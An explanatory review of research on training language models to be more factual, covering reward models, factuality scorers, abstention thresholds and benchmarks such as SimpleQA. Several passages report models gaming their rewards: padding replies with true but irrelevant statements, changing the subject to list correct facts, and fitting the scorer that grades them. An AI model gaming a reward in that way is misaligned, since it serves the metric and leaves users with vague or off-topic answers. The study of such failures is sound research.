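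The "standard" reward model learned from replies by GPT-3.5, which contains more factual knowledge than Llama 2 7B. Many of GPT-3.5's claims about obscure subjects were true, but Llama lacked the knowledge to verify them. A reward model built on Llama therefore learns that unfamiliar claims tend to be true, and gives high scores to claims that Llama makes up.

The "conservative" reward model learned from Llama's own replies. When a subject is unfamiliar to the reward model, it is also unfamiliar to Llama, so most of the claims in Llama's replies about it are false. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

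A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose 70% of the unfamiliar claims in GPT-3.5's replies are true, but only 20% of those in Llama's:

| Reward model trained on | Predicted chance that an unfamiliar claim is true | Expected reward for adding one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's replies | 70% | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 |
| Llama's replies | 20% | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.0 |

Training with the standard reward model encourages Llama to make things up, while training with the conservative one encourages it to leave out details it would otherwise invent. A conservative reward model will also reject some true claims, but Kang and colleagues argue that this does less harm because the language model only loses a detail. In their tests on new replies, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar subjects and the conservative one did not.

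*FLAME* (2024) found a related problem that arises without a reward model. A pretrained model wrote more accurate biographies when given retrieved documents, but fine-tuning it on those biographies made it less factual than fine-tuning it on biographies it had written without them. The retrieval-based biographies presumably contained details the model had not learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning trained it to include such details whether or not it had learned them.

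### Fewer false facts, and vaguer replies

The conservative reward model produced the most accurate replies on both tasks. In this table, the number of false facts for every ten true ones is calculated from the reported shares, so it is approximate:

| Training | Biographies: true facts | Biographies: false per ten true | Plots: true facts | Plots: false per ten true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 11 | 45% | 12 |
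| With the standard reward model | 53% | 9 | 54% | 9 |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 6 | 80% | 2.5 |

Because a model can raise its share of true facts by saying less, Kang and colleagues also plotted the numbers of true and false facts per reply against how unfamiliar the subject was. At every level of unfamiliarity, the model trained with the conservative reward model wrote at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned model, and far fewer false ones. The two reinforcement-learning models wrote about the same number of true facts and differed almost entirely in how many false ones they wrote.

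The fine-tuned model is a fairly weak baseline because its training targets contained many details it may not have learned before fine-tuning. Comparing the two reward models is more informative.

For a test question about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, the fine-tuned model described Sam as a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it wrote only that *Sam and Friends* is a series of short films featuring puppets. "Short films" is wrong, but the answer no longer mentions a dog or a boy. For *The Whales of August*, a film about two elderly sisters, the fine-tuned model named a town, both characters and the actresses who played them, but made mistakes. The model trained with the conservative reward model described the film as being about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

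This kind of vagueness may explain why plot summaries improved more than biographies. A model can describe a plot truthfully in very general terms, but the opening sentence of a Wikipedia biography usually gives dates, a nationality and a profession.

The reward does not depend on whether a reply answers the question. When prompted for the premise of the first *Hobbit* film, the fine-tuned model generated a reply in which the wizard Gandalf visits Bilbo Baggins at home, which is how the story begins. The conservatively trained model's reply described Bilbo as a hobbit who lives in the Shire, a peaceful place in Middle-earth, which is all true but doesn't give the premise.

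### What counts as true in a plot

A plot summary describes fictional events, so it is checked against the story rather than the real world, as a birthplace would be. A checker that tests whether a source supports each claim suits this well. But a reply can mix claims about the story with claims about the work, such as which actor plays a character, and the checker has to distinguish them. Some statements about a story are also open to interpretation, such as explanations of why a character leaves home.

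The prompt in Kang and colleagues' experiment gives only a title, which a novel and its film may share even if their endings differ. A model can therefore describe one version correctly and lose points because the checker uses the article on the other.

Telling the model which version to use doesn't always help. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the plots of original books and told them not to use any film or television adaptation. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 appeared to base its summary of *The Man in the High Castle* on the television series. It also added an amateur scientist who invents a time machine. The model judging the summary made a similar mistake. It marked as missing a film called *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, which is a book in Philip K. Dick's novel and a film only in the series.

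Obscure works are another difficulty, since *WikiPlots* includes any article with a plot section. *OWL* (2025) tested recall of novels with other tasks, such as filling in a character's name missing from a passage. Models did well on famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland* but scored close to zero on some less prominent ones.

The Wikipedia entry for an obscure work may also be short. If it omits an event that the model correctly recalls, the model loses 3 points under Kang and colleagues' reward. A vague reply is more likely to match a short entry, so the reward may favor vagueness partly because of gaps in Wikipedia rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

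### Other tests of plots from memory

Few other tests ask models to recall plots, and those that do mostly use famous works and grade the summary as a whole.

Coronado-Blázquez had six models summarise 50 well-known books from memory, five times each. The same models then scored the results from 1 to 10 against human-written summaries from SparkNotes, a study-guide website. A 6 means that the summary has most of the major plot points but misses key details or characters. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and the highest-scoring, *Pride and Prejudice*, averaged 7.5.

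The scores depend heavily on the judge. Mistral-7B gave an average of 8.8, while Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini each gave 5.4. The scale also doesn't distinguish omissions from inventions. Gemini gave Llama-3.1-8B's summary of *Brave New World* 5 out of 10, although it described the summary's ending as completely made up. A shorter summary that covered half the story correctly and left out the rest could get the same score.

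Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, compared how GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 25 classic books from memory and from the full text. Summaries written from the full text were better on average. But those written from memory were better for a few books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is nearly half a million words long, and *Ulysses* in most of the comparisons. The judges only had to say which summary was more complete, so an invented scene could count in a summary's favour.

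Two tests of film understanding also had models answer from memory, as a check on the main results. In *CineSubBench* (2026), models described 50 films from the title and year alone, and judges compared these descriptions with ones based on the subtitles. Models could produce much of the content from the title and year, and how much plot detail the subtitles added varied between models.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 answered questions about films they were not shown. Each got about 40% right, compared with about 25% for random guessing. They did better on widely discussed topics such as symbolism than on specific images. These scores are weak evidence of plot recall, because the questions were meant to require watching the film. The researchers then removed 151 questions so that models answering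 from memory would score about 25%.

### When the scorer is also the target

Kang and colleagues used FActScore both to label the reward models' training data and to grade the final replies. If FActScore wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the reward model learns to reward such claims, the language model learns to write them, and the final score counts them as true. Such errors affect the comparison between the two reward models less, because FActScore labelled the data for both.

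Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tested for this problem with human graders. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people from Llama-1-7B and scored them with FActScore. They then used direct preference optimisation to train models to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair. They did the same with answers to medical questions. Afterwards, people counted the errors in replies from Llama-1-7B, using the relevant Wikipedia article:

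| Task | Graded by people | Graded by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58.2% → 84.6% | 66.9% → 92.1% |
| Medical questions | 66.2% → 83.8% | 53.4% → 80.6% |

For biographies, the gain was about 25 points with both FActScore and human graders. For medical questions, it was 27 points with FActScore but only 18 with human graders, so about a third of the apparent improvement may have come from fitting the scorer. The human graders also relied on Wikipedia, so they could catch FActScore's mistakes but not Wikipedia's omissions.

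In a second version of the method, Tian and colleagues scored claims for training without FActScore. They turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that gave the most common answer as the claim's score. With Llama 2 7B, FActScore rated 84.6% of the facts in the resulting biographies as correct, compared with 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. This gain can't come from training on FActScore's mistakes. However, the number of correct facts per biography fell from 12.2 to 11.3, whereas training with FActScore raised it to 17.1.

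The style of the replies also changed. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained version of Llama 2 as less conversational than the ordinary fine-tuned version in 66% of 32 samples. Some of the new biographies gave accurate facts in an unnatural order.

Training a model on one kind of text may not make it more accurate on others. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tried several ways of training LLaMA-3-8B on pairs of biographies. Nearly all raised its FActScore on new biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other tests, such as questions with false premises.

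### Correct answers to a different question

A model can also raise its score by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a model in training that was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reply was detailed and had high factual precision.

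The researchers at Meta and the University of Washington had sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per reply to under five seconds. They could therefore use it directly during reinforcement learning, with no reward model to imitate it. Their reward for a reply with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, is

*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first term is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and *R* is 1 if a model judge prefers the reply to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

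They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of this reward and averaged the results over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original's. The second row is a model trained on preference pairs, much as in Tian and colleagues' method:

| Training signal | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
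| Preference pairs, chosen by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The fourth row is clearly better than the third on precision and detail, but it has the lowest win rate in the table because the model had learned to pad its replies with true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a few points and raised the win rate above 50%.

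Rewarding precision alone also increased the number of supported claims, possibly in part because of the "+ 1" in the first term. A reply whose only claim is supported earns 1/2, while a reply with nine claims, all supported, earns 9/10. Longer replies can therefore earn more even when λ is zero.

The researchers used different models to score replies in training and in the final evaluation, to reduce the risk of overfitting to the scorer. VeriScore ran on a Llama model during training and on its original models for the final grading. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance during training, and GPT-4o judged it in the final replies. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search Google in much the same way, so they may share some faults. The researchers acknowledge this risk but did not include a human check, which they say would have cost too much.

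Other methods control padding differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

### Precision, detail and helpfulness together

Some newer methods train a model to judge its own material before it answers. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with models that write out their reasoning first. They used VeriScore to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answers using only the reliable steps. They then fine-tuned the models to produce both the labels and the more cautious answers.

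The table compares this with the earlier methods. Luo and colleagues measure detail by recall, calculated as in F1@K.

| Method | Model and test | Precision | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, FActScore | Llama 2 7B, biographies | 70.1% → 89.5% | 12.2 → 17.1 correct facts |
| Tian and colleagues, model's confidence | Llama 2 7B, biographies | 70.1% → 84.6% | 12.2 → 11.3 correct facts |
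| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, precision and relevance | Llama-3.1-8B, six tests | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 supported claims |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, five tests | 62.9% → 70.4% | Recall 67.7% → 79.0% |

The tests and checkers differ, so only the changes within each row mean much.

Luo and colleagues use the term "helpfulness" for recall, which does not measure whether a reply is useful or relevant. In a separate test with ordinary chatbot questions, their models' replies usually did better than the baselines' on fluency, coherence and accuracy.

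Recall can also fail to reflect a loss of detail, because it stops rising at *K* supported claims. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter after training, but its recall fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. The shorter answers may have dropped mostly repetition and false claims, but the model could also have lost true details without affecting the score.

In the same paper, Luo and colleagues ran their own version of the VeriScore reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* on Llama-3.1-8B. Recall rose by 13 points, but precision rose by only 0.1 points, compared with about 23 in the original paper. They used different training questions, first taught Llama to reason before answering, and used GPT-5 for the checking. Any of these differences in set-up could have contributed to the difference in precision.

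In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let users choose a level of precision, since users differ in how much risk they accept. The prompt asks for a biography and gives a percentage, such as 90%. To make training examples, the researchers took Mistral-7B's own biographies and removed the facts it was least confident in until the rest reached the requested level. They measured precision with FActScore in both training and testing.

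| Requested precision | Biographies that reached it: original model | Biographies that reached it: after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 23.6% |

Even after training, the model missed the requested level more than three-quarters of the time. It met the strictest request, 100% accuracy, more often than the others. A biography with no errors also meets the 80% standard, so a user who wanted 80% would have had a better chance of getting it by asking for 100%, though probably with fewer facts.

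## The argument that grading rewards guessing

In the training experiments above, models abstained more when an abstention earned more than a wrong answer. In a September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that the most influential benchmarks give models no such incentive. They use learning theory to show why a pretrained model makes errors even if its training text contains none, and they blame benchmark grading for the errors that remain after later training.

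### From writing statements to judging them

The theory compares two tasks: writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are drawn at random from all the plausible false statements.

A language model can act as a judge because it gives every statement a probability. If there are *E* plausible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/*E*. With *V* valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

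error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − δ

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors in what the model writes. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the model writes that statement too rarely and writes others in its place, which are mostly errors when errors far outnumber valid statements.

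The last term, δ, measures calibration at the cut-off. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/*E* and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining should make δ small because it trains the model to predict that text, and if δ were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of all those statements together would improve the predictions.

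Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes its error rate 50%. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model names a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

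### Facts that appear once

To apply this to a whole training set, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the model never saw, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 out of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people who have not appeared at all. The model may remember those 200 birthdays, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

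The share of training examples that appear once is the singleton rate. For *N* training examples and at least *E* wrong answers to each question, the theorem says that with 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the floor on the error rate is about 19% for a billion training examples but only about 8% for a million. The paper's rule of thumb, that a 20% singleton rate means errors on at least 20% of birthday facts, therefore applies only to very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it sees and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the floor can't be much higher than that.

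The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each question has one correct answer written in one way, and that test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to each other, so there is no pattern to learn. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but nationalities don't, since a person's name often gives a clue.

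Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a poor model rather than to missing knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials, although the question contained the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before its answer, spelled out the word and counted one.

### Does the bound apply to a model that can abstain?

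A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model abstains far more often than people do in its training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. A calibrated pretrained model can abstain too, but it does so only about as often as people do in that text.

Developers can break that link in later training. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. As a simple example of a system that doesn't hallucinate, they describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

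Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that every model must hallucinate. In one proof, they number all possible models and inputs, then define the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop.

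The dispute is mostly about what to count as a hallucination. In the first proof, even "I don't know" counts as one, because it differs from the answer the proof constructs. In the second, the model must reply yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusing to answer, but they treat it as a sign that the model is incomplete. If abstentions are not errors, their proofs show only that no model can answer everything correctly. OpenAI agrees with that, since some questions have no available answer. It says models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

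### Ten benchmarks and one exception

The second half of the argument is that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to see how common such grading is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields.

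| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option | None |
| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the stored one | None |
| HLE | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as a minimum length | None |
| SWE-bench | A fix that passes the tests | None |
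| WildBench | A model judge's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

The survey is small and deliberately covers the tests that get the most attention. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some accept abstentions. For example, a question in one test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

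It is harder to show that these scores shape training. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the ten benchmarks, while Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that hallucination tests have not been widely adopted. Neither fact shows how developers choose their training rewards. OpenAI is fairly cautious in its own summary, writing that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

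There is better evidence that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing when developers use it as a training reward. In the *TruthRL* experiment, Llama-3.1-8B stopped abstaining after training with such a reward. But a lower benchmark score doesn't always prevent a model's release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini.

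### Putting the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question in the existing benchmarks. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and it states the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. Here are the expected scores for three levels of confidence:

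| Threshold *t* | Penalty | *p* = 60% | *p* = 80% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary grading, and the instruction can then simply ask for a best guess.

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized mistakes, and so have Indian entrance exams such as the JEE. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should always state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that answers more often wins under a small penalty and one that abstains more often wins under a large penalty, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. With a stated threshold, one model can adapt and could do best at every setting, even if the benchmark picks the thresholds at random.

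"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes changing how mainstream benchmarks are scored rather than adding new hallucination tests. A developer whose model abstained when unsure would gain on a new test but still lose points on all the others.

### Behavioural calibration

A model that follows the instruction perfectly answers when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstains when it is below. (The paper's own sentence reverses this.) Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Unlike ordinary calibration, it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

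To audit a model, a tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and compares the numbers of right and wrong answers. Here is a hypothetical result for 100 questions, assuming that the model gives the same answer whenever it answers at all:

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Precision | Right among answers dropped since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | – |
| 0.5 | 70 | 56 | 80% | 4 of 30 (13%) |
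| 0.75 | 50 | 44 | 88% | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 0.9 | 28 | 27 | 96% | 17 of 22 (77%) |

Precision is above the threshold in every row, but this is a weak check, because a model that answered only its 28 safest questions at every threshold would also pass. The last column is more informative. The answers the model drops when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 should be right between 50% and 75% of the time, and 60% of them are. If 90% had been right, the model would have been too cautious.

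Measuring confidence from probabilities is difficult because a correct answer can be worded in a huge number of ways. This kind of audit also avoids that difficulty, because the tester only has to grade the replies.

### Long answers

The scheme fits a question with one answer much better than a request for a biography. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that it would be natural to consider the number of errors.

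Under the any-falsehood rule, the threshold limits how much a model should write. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being true, a text of 13 statements has a 51% chance of containing no errors, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model should stop there. At 0.75 it should stop after five statements. At 0.9 it should stop after two, though few readers would want so short a biography when each statement has a 95% chance of being true.

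Scoring each statement separately removes that limit, and Kang and colleagues trained on a reward of this kind. But if every true statement earns a point, a model can raise its score by padding its text with obvious facts, as some of the trained models described earlier did. A test would still need some measure of relevance or recall, which the proposal doesn't include.

Grading with three outcomes also treats all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that a model can express doubt in other ways, such as asking a question or leaving out a detail. They argue that a test with three outcomes is still better than one with two.

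### Telling a model the penalty

Changing the benchmarks would have a more immediate effect if existing models already responded to a stated penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which Kalai and colleagues credit as a forerunner of their proposal, tested prompts that told models how many points they would get for a correct answer, a wrong one and a refusal. The scores ranged from 8 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one to 1 for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one.

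*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on HLE, GPQA and GSM8K with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models hardly ever abstained, whatever the penalty. Kim and Jung had also found that the size of the penalty made little difference, but their thresholds were no higher than 33%, whereas a penalty of 100 puts the threshold at 99%.

The models could often report some doubt, so Wang and colleagues also tried replacing a model's answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. They scaled the scores to allow for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would get 0. These are some of the results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

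| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models, but none reached 0. With thresholds of at least 91%, most of the gain came from abstaining more, and the remaining losses came from wrong answers given with very high confidence. GPT-5-nano scored best under the rule, probably because its low stated confidence made it abstain almost every time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

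*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. Newer versions have replaced most of the models tested in both studies, so the result may not hold for current models.

However, the models' decisions are related to their confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt that mentioned no threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a measured confidence of about 77%, and it shifted gradually from mostly abstaining below that level to mostly answering above it. GPT-4o therefore behaved as if it had a threshold of its own. Wang and colleagues relied on the confidence that models state, which they acknowledge may not match the confidence the models act on.

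Stating the points in the prompt can also have some effect on how often a model abstains. In the PopQA experiment by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions under a plain prompt, but 56% under a prompt that offered 0.4 points for abstaining, asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as truthfulness. Only 64.5% of its answers under the second prompt were right, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining. It averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining.

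The same model barely responded to penalties on HLE, so rewarding abstention in a prompt may work better than penalising errors. That would favour the version of the scheme that Kalai and colleagues preferred in 2026, which gives credit for abstentions. But the two experiments used different questions and prompts, so they don't establish which approach works better.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

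If prompts are not enough, developers can train models with the proposed instruction. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this, using a random threshold for each training question and a reward that included the matching penalty. But the trained model abstained and hallucinated at about the same rates whatever the threshold in the prompt, and it abstained too often even when the threshold was 0. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, separate models trained for different penalties did better than one model that had to adapt.

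He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the arithmetic of training. The usual method samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight replies abstain and six are wrong:

| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | After subtracting the average: abstained / wrong | After dividing as well: abstained / wrong |
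|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 0.9 | −9 | 6.75 / −2.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 |

The division removes the difference between the two thresholds. The size of the penalty can affect the result only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups contained all three.

He and colleagues left out the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. Multiplying all three rewards by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

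They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and factual questions, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and precision rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore learn to adapt to the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped, but its precision was still well below 90% when the threshold was 0.9.

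Benchmark makers have been slower to change. Kalai and colleagues were still arguing for the change in 2026, and Wang and colleagues had to add their own penalties to the prompts for HLE and GPQA. Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience, do take points off for wrong answers.

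## SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience: penalising wrong answers

TriviaQA no longer separates the strongest models, and its usual score does not reward abstaining. Two newer sets of short factual questions address these problems. SimpleQA, released by OpenAI in 2024, has much harder questions and counts abstentions separately. AA-Omniscience, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, also subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

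### Questions written to defeat GPT-4

Wei and colleagues had human annotators write SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. An annotator couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because both "Chicago" and the name of their law firm would be right. The question had to ask for the city or the company. A typical question in the final set asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (The answer is Michio Sugeno.)

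The annotator also saw answers to each draft question from four OpenAI models, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let some easier questions through, so that the test would also be useful for small models.

A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped questions on which the two annotators' answers differed. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of the 56, 15 were right, 13 were the third annotator's mistakes, and 28 were marked wrong because of a fault in the question or the stored answer. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. One faulty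 question was about the year in which John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, but the car appeared there in both 2014 and 2015.

### A headline score that still rewards guessing

SimpleQA's headline F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision on attempted questions. With *c* correct answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions,

F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

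A wrong answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and an abstention adds only 1, so errors are penalised more than abstentions. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole, which Adam Kalai pointed out to them. A model can raise its expected score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. Less confident guesses can also raise the score. Replacing an abstention with a guess always adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right. Guessing therefore raises the score, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

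GPT-4o abstained on 1% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 35%. Claude's F-score was slightly lower, at 35.0%, but it gave 25 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-4o, and about nine fewer right ones.

Wei and colleagues suggest a score that avoids the loophole by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempted questions right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested in 2024 came close. They did not use such a score as their headline measure, noting that any choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

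### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that many of SimpleQA's questions were near-copies of each other. It has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
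| Remove other near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

The new version of SimpleQA also corrects some stored answers and grades numbers differently. SimpleQA's stored answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the original judge marked "8,333" wrong. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Accepting such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by about two points.

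The new instructions also change the grading of replies that list several possible answers without choosing one. The judge now counts them as abstentions instead of marking them wrong. If a reply settles on one answer, the judge grades that answer.

These are some of the results from 2025. The shares of wrong answers and the last column are calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
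|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% | −41.3 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a full point for each wrong answer puts their scores 44 points apart.

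Scores have risen quickly since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, got 72.1% right, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With web search, models get nearly everything right, so Haas and colleagues recommend the test only for closed-book use.

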